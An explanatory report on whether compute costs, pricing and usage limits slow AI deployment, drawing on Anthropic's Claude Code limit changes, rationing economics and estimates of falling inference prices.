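# Do compute costs, prices and usage limits slow the deployment of AI?

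## What the question means

Generative AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on specialised chips in data centres, and every user request takes up some of that computing power, or compute. Each additional request therefore costs the provider money, whereas for most earlier internet services it cost almost nothing. AI companies recover the cost through prices, limit how much each subscriber can use, and sometimes turn new customers away. Observers disagree about how much these costs, prices and limits slow deployment, meaning the use of AI systems across the economy. Any such slowdown would be an unintended result of market conditions, unlike a company's or government's deliberate decision to hold back for safety.

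Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, shows how such a ceiling can affect customers. It works as an agent, taking many steps on its own, and uses far more computing power than a single answer would. Subscribers get a usage allowance for every five hours, and in late March 2026 some used it up in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain* (2026) reported that one subscriber to a top plan saw the meter jump from 21% to 100% on a single prompt. Anthropic replied that it had made the five-hour allowance run down faster during weekday peak hours to manage growing demand, but had not changed weekly allowances. It said about 7% of users would reach session limits that they would not have reached before.

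Scarcity was only part of the explanation. Lydia Hallie of Anthropic also pointed to users' very long sessions, which give the model more text to process, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*. In May the company gained access to a data centre with more than 220,000 processors and, according to Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, doubled the five-hour limits and ended the peak-hour reduction.

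On its own, the episode provides little evidence about how fast the economy is adopting AI. Capacity was short at certain hours for some weeks, and the shortage affected a minority of subscribers. Whether they got less done depends on whether they moved the work to the evening, paid for more usage, switched to a competitor or gave up.

### Tokens, subscriptions and limits

AI companies need compute to train models and to run them. Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) can occupy tens of thousands of processors for weeks or months. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and the compute it needs grows with use. Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI policy, told Scientific American that if ten times more people use AI ten times more heavily, providers need close to 100 times more compute. Customers also compete for compute with the company's own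 researchers. Heim cited reports that about 60% of compute went to research and development, so a shortage for customers partly results from how a company divides its compute.

Usage is measured in tokens, which are small pieces of text, often parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of 100 tokens to 75 English words. Under usage-based billing, a customer pays for the tokens the model reads and, often at a different rate, for those it writes. Some models also write intermediate reasoning that the customer never sees, which OpenAI bills as output. A model with a lower price per token can therefore cost more per job. Suppose one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 200,000 tokens to finish a job, while a second costs $5 per million and uses 600,000. The job costs $2 with the first model and $3 with the second.

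Most individual subscribers pay a flat monthly fee instead. Flat fees suit services where heavy users cost the provider little more than light ones, but Heim said that ten times the AI use costs the provider roughly ten times as much. An Anthropic notice that Willison (2025) reproduced mentioned a customer on a $200 plan who had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage". Agents have widened the gap between fees and costs because they can run day and night without anyone typing. Anthropic's head of growth, Amol Avasare, said the company had designed its Max plan for heavy chat, before Claude Code existed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown*.

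Usage limits cap how much a customer may use in a given period. Most paid Claude plans have two, one covering the five hours after the customer's first message and the other covering a week. Anthropic reserves the right to change both to manage capacity. In October 2026 it removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on the $200 plan, as EconoTimes reported in *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). A subscriber who runs out can wait or move to a larger plan. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, a subscriber can also carry on at once by prepaying for credits and then paying by the token, at the standard rates for software developers.

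### When a constraint binds

Suppose a provider can serve 1,000 units of work an hour, but customers want 1,300 at today's price. The provider can raise the price until customers want only 1,000, or keep the price and cap each customer's usage until the total fits. Both methods of rationing deliver 1,000 units of work, but they differ in who goes without. A higher price drives out the work that customers will pay least for, which puts poorer customers at a disadvantage, while a cap falls on the heaviest users, however valuable their work.

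Heim had the impression that AI companies preferred limits, so that everybody could have some access, though he expected them to ration more by price eventually. In practice, providers use both. The programmer Kent Beck writes in *Starving Genies* that casual users get free but capped access, while developers pay by the token without a cap. Credits combine the two in a single subscription. Tokens cost the subscriber nothing extra up to the limit, and the full rate applies beyond it. If a subscriber stops at the limit because that rate is too high, the constraint is price, even though it is labelled a limit on the screen.

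Economists call a constraint binding if loosening it would change what people do, so a usage limit binds if a looser one would raise use. The share of customers who reach a limit can understate its effect on total use, because 5% of subscribers can account for much more than 5% of the tokens, as the customer on the $200 plan suggests. The reported shares are low. Anthropic expected the weekly limits it introduced in 2025 to apply to fewer than 5% of subscribers, and the 7% of March 2026 is also a small minority.

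Reaching a limit is also an imperfect sign that it reduces use. A programmer who uses less all morning to avoid running out never reaches the limit, but would use more without it. Someone who runs out and finishes the job after dinner may use as much over the week as they would have without the limit. The peak-hour change in March did not alter weekly allowances, so for people who can shift their work this way, it affected when they worked more than how much. Several constraints can also apply at once. If an employer's spending cap stops its staff before they reach the provider's limit, raising that limit won't increase their use.

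### Availability, adoption and intensity of use

Deployment has three parts, and a shortage can affect them differently. Availability is whether a customer can get the product at all. For example, GitHub suspended new sign-ups for several plans of its coding assistant when agents strained its capacity, according to Techzine's *AI pressure forces GitHub to make changes to Copilot offering*. Adoption is the share of people or firms that use AI. Intensity of use is how much each adopter uses, for instance in tokens per employee.

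Researchers have drawn similar distinctions for older technologies. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *Technology Diffusion*, point out that the traditional measure counts a company as an adopter whether one worker uses the technology or all of them do. They suggest measures that reflect both how many adopt a technology and how much they use it. Card payments per person, for example, equal the share of people who have a card multiplied by the average number of payments per cardholder. How much a technology is used can matter a great deal. According to research they cite, differences in how intensively cotton mills used their spindles and looms accounted for most of the productivity differences between countries around 1910.

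A usage limit can lower the intensity of AI use while adoption rises. In an invented firm of 100 people, 20 programmers use an AI assistant in January, at 500,000 tokens a week each. The provider then sets a weekly limit of 350,000 tokens per user, and nobody buys extra. During the year, 40 colleagues from other departments start using the assistant, at 150,000 tokens a week each, well within the limit.

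| | January | December, with the limit | December, had there been no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff using the assistant | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Tokens per week, whole firm | 10 million | 13 million | 16 million |
| Tokens per week, per user | 500,000 | about 217,000 | about 267,000 |

Adoption has tripled while average intensity has fallen by more than half. Most of that fall is due to the newcomers, who are light users and would have lowered the average to 267,000 even without the limit. The effect of the limit is the difference between the last two columns, which is 3 million tokens a week, or about 19% of what the firm would otherwise have used. A survey of only whether the firm used AI would have missed all of this, since the firm used it in both months.

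Usage data can separate the two margins for at least one product. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines the accounts of organisations that subscribe to ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for workplaces. These customers generated about seven times as many tokens in March 2026 as in June 2025. Firms that had adopted by June 2025 generated roughly four times as many, so they accounted for about half of the growth and new customers for the rest. Among US public companies, larger firms were more likely to adopt but used less per employee, so higher adoption does not always come with heavier use. All five researchers work for OpenAI or were paid by it as contractors, and the data exclude personal accounts and the use of other companies' models.

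### Slow compared with what?

The firm in the table also shows why "slow" needs a comparison. Its use of AI grew by 30% over the year but was still 19% lower than it would otherwise have been.

In the first sense of "slow", deployment is slow if it is slower than it would have been without the constraint. This is the sense that matters for whether compute costs and limits slow AI down, but nobody can observe directly what would have happened otherwise. The answer also depends on which constraint is removed. Compared with free and unlimited compute, AI deployment is certainly slowed, but so is electricity use, because people have to pay for electricity too. A more useful comparison keeps a price that covers the cost of serving customers and removes only the shortage: the usage limits, the closed sign-ups and whatever scarcity adds to the price.

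AI deployment can grow fast and still be slowed by a shortage of compute. The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute* reports that traffic through OpenAI's interface for developers rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion by the end of March 2026. OpenAI's finance chief said the company was shelving projects over the same months because it lacked compute. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion while the company rationed access. Both companies probably grew less than they could have, but these figures don't show how much less. Revenue is also only a loose guide to use, because it changes with prices too.

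A second sense compares deployment with its own earlier pace. This is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to causes. Comin and Mestieri note that the share of adopters of a new technology tends to follow an S-shaped curve, often the logistic

L(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where K is the level at which adoption settles in the long run, b is the speed and a fixes the curve's place in time. Growth is quickest when adoption stands at K/2. After that fewer people join in each period, simply because fewer are left, so a falling pace of adoption need not mean that any constraint has tightened.

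Whether a usage limit has risen or fallen also depends on the starting point. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a permanent 25% rise in the standard weekly limits for Claude Code. A temporary 50% increase was in force at the time, so the new limits were about 17% lower than the ones users already had (1.25 divided by 1.5 is about 0.83). Reece (2026), a blogger, concluded the change was bad news.

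The third sense compares actual use with what the models' abilities would permit. A firm can be very slow in this sense without coming near a limit, for example because it has not worked out which tasks to hand over to AI or who should check the results. More compute would do little for such a firm. Chatterji and colleagues draw on a long line of research which holds that a general-purpose technology brings benefits only after experiments, further investment and changes in organisation.

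Much of the disagreement is about which of these gaps is large and what causes it. One view is that demand is growing faster than the supply of chips and power, and that the shortage slows deployment. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that demand is growing roughly tenfold a year, plausibly faster than supply, though it calls its estimates highly uncertain. A second view is that the cost of any given ability falls so quickly that cost constraints on deployment keep easing. A third is that organisations change too slowly for compute to be what limits them. The three views differ on how long the shortage will last, how buyers respond when prices rise or they reach usage limits, and what would slow deployment if compute were plentiful.

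## The view that scarce capacity is holding deployment back

Lennart Heim argued in an interview with Scientific American that AI companies cannot build data centres fast enough to serve everyone who wants to use their models. Steve Newman made a similar case in *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in his newsletter, Second Thoughts. Both argue that the cost of heavy use leads companies to ration the capacity they have.

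### How heavy use leads to rationing

Agents have made flat monthly fees hard to sustain. According to Newman, software engineers often run several agents at once and can easily use more tokens in a day than a casual ChatGPT user might in a year.

Suppose a provider charges 100 subscribers a flat fee of $20 a month, so it takes in $2,000. Each of its 95 light users costs $8 to serve and each of its five heavy users costs $400, for a total of $2,760. A fee of $28 would cover that if everybody stayed, but light users could probably find a better deal elsewhere. If 45 of them left, the provider would take in $1,540 and spend $2,400. If it instead kept the $20 fee and capped each subscriber at $100 worth of compute a month, its costs would fall to $1,260 and the cap would not affect the light users. "At some point, you have to rate limit," Heim said. He added that such limits appear mostly on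 monthly plans, where the fee does not rise with use.

The provider in this example would cap its heavy users even if it could rent as many processors as it liked, because serving them costs more than they pay. The argument from scarcity holds only if providers also can't add capacity as fast as customers want it.

Heim supports that premise with evidence from the supply chain. Software companies are used to growing tenfold or a hundredfold at short notice, but AI companies have to wait for factories and power plants. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026, and customers were still asking for more. Heim said TSMC would go bankrupt if it built factories and could not keep them about 80% busy, so it is wary of building for demand that may not arrive. Makers of the gas turbines that data centres need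 for power had seen no growth for a decade before AI companies asked them for many times more. Memory makers want to expand but lack the specialised factory space.

According to Newman, growth was easier in the first years after ChatGPT because chipmakers were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch much of that capacity to AI. He thinks the capacity left to divert is running out. One analyst he cites expected AI to take most of the world's production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% of it in 2027.

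Caution also caused part of the shortage. An AI company that builds too much has spent huge sums on idle machines, and Heim pointed out that nobody can forecast demand well enough to build exactly the right amount. Albergotti (2026), in *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation*, wrote that people at several leading AI companies had told him they feared they had spent too little. Only a few months earlier, people had been talking about a bubble and data centres that nobody would need. Companies that underestimate demand stay short of capacity for some time, because new capacity takes so long to arrive.

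Newman's best evidence that the shortage is real is the rent for old chips. Nvidia's H100, a four-year-old processor, had been getting cheaper to rent as newer chips came out, but in 2026 its rent began to rise sharply. This is better evidence of scarcity than any usage limit, because a company may limit usage for many reasons, while rent depends on what all the bidders in the market will pay.

Newman writes that "the brief era of universal access to cutting-edge AI is ending". For some years anyone could use the best models free or for about $20 a month. He now pays Anthropic and OpenAI $200 a month each, and some engineers spend hundreds of dollars a day. People and companies who can't afford this may struggle to compete. He also argues that China, which US export controls have largely cut off from advanced chips, has far too few data centres to use AI as intensively as Americans do. He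 says the crunch may slow technical progress but won't stop it.

These claims are mainly about who can use the best models and how heavily. Neither Heim nor Newman estimates how much the shortage reduces AI use across the economy.

### Why limits and not higher prices

Heim thought that AI companies preferred limits to higher prices because limits give everybody some access. In *Is the Price System or Rationing More Effective in Getting a Commodity to Those Who Need It Most?* (1977), the economist Martin Weitzman compared selling a scarce good at a market price with giving everyone an equal share. Prices do better when people's needs differ widely and their incomes don't, because those who need more will pay more. Equal shares do better when needs are similar and incomes are very unequal, because what people will pay then depends mostly on how rich they are.

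A linear version makes the comparison exact. Let a customer's purchases at price p be

x = A − Bλp + ε,

where A and B are constants, ε is how far this customer's need lies above or below the average, and λ is how much a dollar matters to them, which is higher for poorer people. The ideal share is the average amount plus ε. Equal shares ignore ε, so their average squared error is the variance of ε. A price p* that matches demand to supply takes account of ε but also responds to λ, and its average squared error is B²p*² times the variance of λ. The price therefore comes closer to the ideal when

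Var(ε) > B²p*² Var(λ).

Suppose there are ten units of capacity per customer, and one customer should ideally get 14 and another 6. Giving each customer ten units leaves both four units from their ideal amounts. If the units are sold instead, and differences in wealth shift each customer's purchases three units from the ideal, selling works better than equal shares. If the ideal amounts are 11 and 9, equal shares are off by only one unit and work better than selling.

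People's needs for AI differ enormously, as the comparison between engineers and casual users suggests, and this favours rationing by price. However, a usage limit suits varied needs better than equal shares would, because casual users never reach it and only heavy users get less than they want. Differences in income also matter more among individuals than among firms. A student and a bank's programmer may need the same number of tokens for the same sort of job, but the bank can pay far more. Between two companies, willingness to pay is a better guide to what the work is worth. AI companies commonly sell capped plans to individuals and charge developers by the token, which roughly fits this pattern, whatever their reasons.

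A shortage of computing capacity can lower adoption if providers respond by raising prices, because higher prices discourage people who were unsure whether to start using AI. Usage limits mostly reduce how much heavy users do.

Commercial motives also affect how providers charge for use. In 2026 Anthropic planned to move some heavy use onto billing by the token. From 15 June, programs that run Claude automatically and tools made by other companies would have drawn on a separate monthly credit, worth $20 for Pro subscribers and up to $200 for Enterprise customers. Anyone who used up the credit would have paid developers' rates. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) reported that Anthropic paused the plan just before it was due to take effect, saying it wanted to fit the plan better to how people used the product. The article gave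 competition as a likely reason, since OpenAI was considering steep price cuts and Anthropic was preparing to go public. A company that raises prices during a shortage can lose customers it will want back once new data centres open.

Tightening a usage limit effectively raises the price for heavy users only. If a provider cuts the allowance on a $100 plan by 17%, a subscriber who uses the full allowance pays about 20% more for each unit of work, while one who stays below the new limit pays the same as before. Providers can also tighten limits at certain hours or for certain models, but they can't easily vary a monthly fee that way.

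AI companies can also save compute by serving answers that take less of it to produce. ChatGPT's Auto setting sends each question either to a model that thinks for a long time or to one that replies at once, and Heim noted that Anthropic had made a smaller model, Claude Sonnet, its default. Some weeks before the complaints of March 2026, the head of Claude Code said that Anthropic had lowered a default setting for how the model thinks. Newman counts at least three times when botched attempts to free capacity accidentally made Claude Code "dumber", once for more than a month. Customers who get worse answers may never reach a usage limit, so counts of those who do don't measure this kind of rationing.

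### Changes to limits since 2025

Anthropic's announcements give a fairly continuous record of its usage limits. Until August 2025 its paid plans had only a limit that reset every five hours. On 28 August it added a weekly limit on all use and another on Claude Opus 4 (The Decoder, *Anthropic will set new weekly usage limits for Claude subscribers starting August*, 2025). Anthropic told subscribers by email that most Pro users could expect 40 to 80 hours a week with the Sonnet 4 model (reproduced in AI Central, *Anthropic Raises its Prices*). That was enough to fill an ordinary working week with one copy of Claude at a time, but running several at once would use it up sooner.

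Anthropic (2025) doubled both the five-hour and weekly limits for individual subscribers in the last week of December 2025. Anthropic's *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled the five-hour limits from 13 to 28 March, except between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, which is morning in America and afternoon in Europe. Before that offer ended, Anthropic made allowances run down faster during the same peak hours. Some of the anger in late March may therefore have come from users losing a temporary bonus at about the same time as a real cut took effect.

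Anthropic did not formally announce the peak-hour cut, and customers learned of it from an engineer's post on X, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours*. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the cut affected subscribers on the $20 Pro plan most, while only around 2% of those on the $200 plan noticed a real difference. The cut therefore worked partly like a price, since customers who paid more were largely exempt.

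When Anthropic loosened its five-hour limits in May, it credited its new compute deals. It also raised weekly limits by 50% from 13 May (Anthropic, *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*, 2026) and extended that offer four times over the summer, according to Notebookcheck. On 14 September, it replaced the offer with a smaller, permanent increase of 25%. Anthropic said it chose that level after working out how much capacity it could sustain (Saini, *Anthropic raises Claude Code weekly limits by 25% for paid plans*, 2026).

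The table shows these changes on one scale, where the standard limits of autumn 2025 equal 100. It covers Claude Code on individual paid plans, leaves out the two-week offer in March, and assumes that Anthropic announced every change.

| Period | Five-hour limit, weekday peak | Five-hour limit, other hours | Weekly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 28 August 2025 | 100 | 100 | none |
| From 28 August 2025 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
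| 25–31 December 2025 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Late March to May 2026 | below 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mid-May to 13 September 2026 | 200 | 200 | 150 |
| From 14 September 2026 | 200 | 200 | 125 |
| From 30 October 2026, verified Ultra accounts | none | none | 125 |

The last row refers to the $200 plan, which Anthropic renamed Ultra on 30 October. CafeF's *Claude Max 20x đổi tên thành Ultra, bỏ giới hạn 5 giờ* reported that weekly limits did not change. On 10 November, Anthropic offered every Pro, Max, Ultra and Team subscriber a free reset, which restores an allowance the customer has already used. According to Exame (2026), the company was making up for faults that had charged some users for more than they had used.

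The weekly column is the better guide to how much work a plan allows. Someone who usually exhausts the week's allowance by Thursday gains little from a doubled five-hour limit, because it only lets them use up the same allowance sooner. By the weekly measure, subscribers could do more in October 2026 than a year earlier, though less than in the summer and far less than the heaviest users could before any weekly limit existed. Sheetal Lalwani, co-founder of the Indian payments company Juspay, may have had these declines in mind when he said that subscription allowances were "already one-fifth of their peak", but he named no provider and gave no measurements.

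OpenAI and Google have changed their limits too, and not always in the same direction as Anthropic. By the end of October, OpenAI's Pro plans, at $100, $200 and $500 a month, had no five-hour limit in its coding tool Codex, according to CafeF. In November OpenAI admitted that it had deducted too little from subscribers' allowances when they used two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. After the correction, users reached their limits 40% faster with Astra and 25% faster with Sol, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's GPT-6.2 honeymoon is over*. If that means the same work now takes 1.4 times as much of the allowance with Astra, a subscriber can do about 29% less than in the week before. Google once promised buyers of the top plan for its coding tool Antigravity "No weekly rate limit". Users complained on the company's forum, in *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, that they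 had to wait more than two days to use Claude models in the tool, and then found that Google had changed the wording to "Highest weekly rate limits".

### Other signs of unserved demand

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has said that it is constrained by compute, and Google has restricted Meta's access to its Gemini models. If a shortage was the reason for the restriction, Google was rationing access even for one of the richest companies in the world, which could easily have paid more. Rationing would then extend beyond its most visible form, the limits on $20 subscriptions.

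Albergotti reports that OpenAI closed Sora, its video-generation service, to free compute for other uses. By then, four million developers a week were using Codex, its coding tool. People who made videos with Sora lost a product, but the processors stayed busy, and coders may have gained as much use as video makers lost. A company with plenty of chips might also close a service that earned too little for the compute it used. The closure suggests that OpenAI had more valuable uses for its compute than video, but it doesn't show whether total use of AI grew more slowly.

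Some buyers in India have the money for AI chips but cannot get them quickly. Kawale and Srivastav (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* that start-ups wait three to four months for the specialised processors known as GPUs. Many get free credits from cloud companies, so cost is hardly a problem in their first year. Sellers favour customers who commit for three years, which is hard for a young company that can't predict its needs. Juspay has the cash but also has to wait. "Right now, I don't have enough GPUs, and I am bottlenecked," said Juspay's Lalwani, who expected to wait three to six months for those he had been promised.

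This comes closer than a usage limit to showing that scarce capacity holds companies back, since these companies say they would use more if they could get it. One investor said that an engineering team can lose a quarter waiting. But the companies are waiting for machines of their own, and many of them could buy tokens from OpenAI or Anthropic in the meantime. Juspay does about 95% of its AI-assisted coding with freely available models on chips it controls, because Lalwani reckons that buying the same work as tokens could cost five or ten times as much. If a company like this can't get enough chips, it can buy tokens at a much higher price, so the shortage will partly raise its spending and only partly reduce its use.

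Some companies can't use tokens in place of their own processors. CynLr, an Indian robotics company, needs processors wired directly to its robots, because an arm that has to stop before it hits a wall can't wait for a response from a distant data centre. For the same reason, it can't use India's public pool of more than 38,000 subsidised chips. CynLr's founder also estimated that running a robot the way large language models run today could cost $2 million to $3 million a year, compared with $230,000 for workers covering three shifts. "Nobody will adopt that," he said. Shorter waits for chips would not remove that obstacle, which is the cost of compute.

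### When a limit isn't a sign of shortage

Anthropic has given reasons for its limits that have little to do with a lack of chips. Its 2025 email complained of customers who shared accounts, resold access or ran Claude around the clock. It linked all of this to strain on its systems, so the motives overlap. But a company with spare capacity would also want to stop one subscriber from reselling a $200 plan to ten others. In October 2026, Anthropic dropped the five-hour limit for verified Ultra accounts but kept it on newer accounts until it had checked them, citing fraud and abuse, Infobae reported.

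Limits also give customers a reason to buy a more expensive plan. By Anthropic's figures, the $100 plan has five times the weekly allowance of the $20 Pro plan and the $200 plan has ten times, so customers who use their full allowance pay the same price per unit on all three. Google sells two versions of its top plan, at about $100 and $200, which differ in how much use they include. Access to particular models can also be a reason to upgrade. Anthropic's Fable models are included in the Max and Ultra plans, while Pro subscribers pay for them by use, according to the company's *Claude Fable models on your plan*. Mobile phone companies sold data in similar tiers, and they would have had reason to do so even with plenty of spare capacity.

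Some customers reach a limit only because of a mistake. In June 2026 about 3% of Claude Code's Pro and Max subscribers saw an incorrect weekly limit, which stopped some of them from sending messages, according to ASCII.jp's *Claude Code、誤って利用制限 影響ユーザーはリセット対応* (2026). The November resets had a similar cause. After OpenAI's correction that month, users reached their limits sooner, although the company had announced no fall in capacity. Some users on Reddit still suspected a shortage, which nobody outside OpenAI could easily disprove.

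The timing of usage limits supports the scarcity argument more than their existence does. Anthropic cut allowances when most people were working and raised them in the evenings and over the holidays, when demand was likely to be lower. It raised them again in the month it gained a large data centre. A company that used limits only to catch cheats or sell bigger plans would have little reason to vary them by time of day. But most of the changes were increases, which weakens any claim of a lasting shortage. A shortage that new capacity can relieve within weeks delays use, and some of the delayed work gets done later.

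It is hard to tell how much work a given limit prevents, because customers don't know what their allowance is. Saini points out that Anthropic publishes no token figures for its weekly limits, and the amount of work they cover varies with the model and the length of the conversation. Two customers on the same plan may not have the same limits. In October, according to CafeF, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared two $200 accounts on the same day with the same model and found that one had a five-hour allowance about 19% larger than the other's but a weekly allowance about 20% smaller. SemiAnalysis suspected that Anthropic was running an experiment on its users. Such an experiment would be one way to measure the effects of limits.

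A lawsuit over Anthropic's advertising concerned this uncertainty. Anthropic had sold its $100 and $200 Max plans as giving "5x or 20x more usage" than Pro, but those multiples applied to each five-hour session, not to the weekly limits. Two subscribers calculated that, for one Claude model, the $200 plan gave only six times Pro's weekly use and the $100 plan 3.5 times. On 6 November 2026, Alex Tse, a federal magistrate judge in San Francisco, let their main claims go ahead, according to Constantin (2026), *Anthropic reportedly must face claims its Claude Max ads misled users*. He noted that the explanation about sessions was "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages. He also found that customers could reasonably take the promise to cover a month's use because they pay by the month.

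The ruling means only that the advertising was plausibly misleading, and a court has yet to decide whether it was. According to Infobae's *Juez permitió seguir una demanda contra Anthropic por la publicidad* (2026), Tse also rejected a complaint that Anthropic had acted unfairly by changing limits in the middle of a billing period, because the company's terms allow this. Anthropic now says the $200 plan provides ten times Pro's weekly allowance, while the subscribers estimated six times. If customers who study their usage closely can differ this much from the company over a ratio, outsiders are unlikely to be able to work out from announced limits how many tokens people would have used without them.

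## The view that falling costs keep deployment growing

A job that costs too much to give to an AI model this year may cost a tenth as much next year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of the first AI system able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model, for $50,000. If costs fell tenfold a year, the fast end of Epoch's estimate, the job would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. On this view, high prices and scarce capacity mostly just delay the use of AI for a short time.

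Customers who don't want to wait can use a smaller model or an open one, which anybody with suitable chips can run. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected a shortage of compute to raise the price of the best models while everyday users moved to smaller, cheaper ones. It thought those users wouldn't have to lose any abilities, since small models would soon match today's best. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) makes the bolder claim that each tenfold fall in cost opens up a market more than ten times as large, but supports it with an analogy to Watt's steam engine.

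How long a customer has to wait depends on how fast costs fall. If a job costs C today and is worth V to the customer, and costs fall by a factor of f each year, the wait in years is

t = ln(C/V) / ln f.

A job that costs $50 and is worth $10 would break even in about eight months if costs fall tenfold a year, in one year if they fall fivefold a year, and in just over three years if they fall by 40% a year. Published estimates of the rate of decline cover that whole range.

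### How fast costs are falling

The highest estimates of how fast prices are falling come from tracking the cheapest model that can reach a given score on a standard test. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports that the yearly declines in that research range from ninefold to 900-fold, depending on the score. Epoch AI has since called the research less than ideal evidence. It leaves out the extra tokens that newer models use for reasoning, and developers may have tuned their models to well-known tests.

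Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, counted those extra tokens. They multiplied archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the tokens each model used, which gave the cost of running a whole test. They then estimated

log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(score) + β₂ · t,

where t is time and β₂ gives the yearly change in cost at a fixed score. They concentrated on models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. For these, costs fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. Their data on software engineering were too thin to rule out no fall at all. Costs also fell much faster for high scores than for low ones. In the top band of the science test they fell 31-fold a year, and in the bottom band only 1.7-fold.

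Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI published a newer estimate, *The Plunging Price of Thought*, in September 2026. They found that the price of reaching a given level of performance had fallen by an average of 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, across five tests of mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from the report. OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question, and within 18 months GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents. Prices fell by an average of 66% a quarter (about 75-fold a year) just after a model first reached a new level, but by 32% a quarter (less than fivefold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman warn that real users save less than these figures suggest because they don't keep switching to the cheapest model.

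Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured list prices across the whole market. Suppose one company sells a model at $5 all year, and in June a rival brings out a more capable model, also at $5. Neither company has changed a price, but buyers now get more for their money. Zhu captures this by fitting

log p = α + βθ + δ,

where p is the price per token, θ is the model's ability, β is how much more an abler model costs, and δ is a separate term for each month. The change in δ is the price change at constant ability. From January 2025 to July 2026 it came to a fall of about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. The price of any one model fell by only about 7% a year, so a customer had to switch models to get most of the saving.

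Zhu's estimate depends on which tests are used to measure ability. Leaving out six tests whose questions may have leaked into training data lowers it to around 30% a year, and most versions of that lower estimate are also consistent with no fall. Half of the decline came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no decline from January to July 2026, though the margin of error runs from a 17% fall to a 32% rise. Those months include the spring shortage, but Zhu does not link the two, and list prices leave out any discounts.

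*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) sorts models into three price bands. Token prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest band and every 1.55 years in the middle one, while the most expensive models showed no clear trend. The curves behind these estimates fit the data poorly. Du also uses GPT-4 at $30 per million tokens as an example of the middle band, although both the model and the price belong in the top band by Du's own definition.

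The table applies the waiting-time formula to these estimates, assuming that each rate continues. The last column shows how much longer a customer would wait if a shortage doubled the price.

| Estimate | What it follows | Yearly fall | Wait for a tenfold fall | Added wait if the price doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach a test score | 13-fold | 11 months | 3 months |
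| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a test at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 12 to 17 months | 4 to 5 months |
| Du, cheapest band | Price per token | 47% | 3.7 years | 13 months |
| Zhu | Price per token at fixed ability, whole market | 40% | 4.5 years | 16 months |

The fast rates of price decline apply to a firm that tests every new model and switches supplier whenever it finds a cheaper one. Some buyers seem to behave a little like this. When Zhu weighted the prices of 56 models sold through one marketplace in 2025 by the tokens customers used, the estimated decline increased from 86% to 95% a year. But this is a small sample from a marketplace that makes switching easy.

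### Where the savings come from

Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a model running on one chip. Each token takes up

max( pN / (bB), 2N / C )

seconds of the chip's time. N is the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training, and p is the memory each one takes up. The chip handles b requests together, reads B bytes of memory a second and does C calculations a second. It has to read the whole model from memory, at a cost that the b requests share, and do the arithmetic for each request. Whichever takes longer sets the cost.

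A model with half the parameters costs half as much to run on the same chip. Developers can make a smaller model by distillation, which means training it to imitate a larger one. They can also cut costs by storing parameters less precisely. Other models use only some of their parameters for each token. Du notes that one DeepSeek model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion at a time, which cuts the arithmetic about 18-fold.

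Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate such improvements from better hardware and stronger competition. Many companies can sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to cost, and any faster fall among other models probably reflects shrinking profit margins. Erdil's results support the assumption, since companies selling two open Llama models seemed to charge less than twice the rental cost of the chips. On the science test, the figures of Gundlach and colleagues multiply out as

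1.15 (competition) × 1.43 (hardware) × 3.2 (more efficient models) ≈ 5.3.

On the mathematics test, competition contributed a factor of about 2.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the hardware factor at about 1.3, which would make the efficiency factor slightly larger. It also notes that the gain of roughly threefold a year is close to the measured rate of progress in training efficiency.

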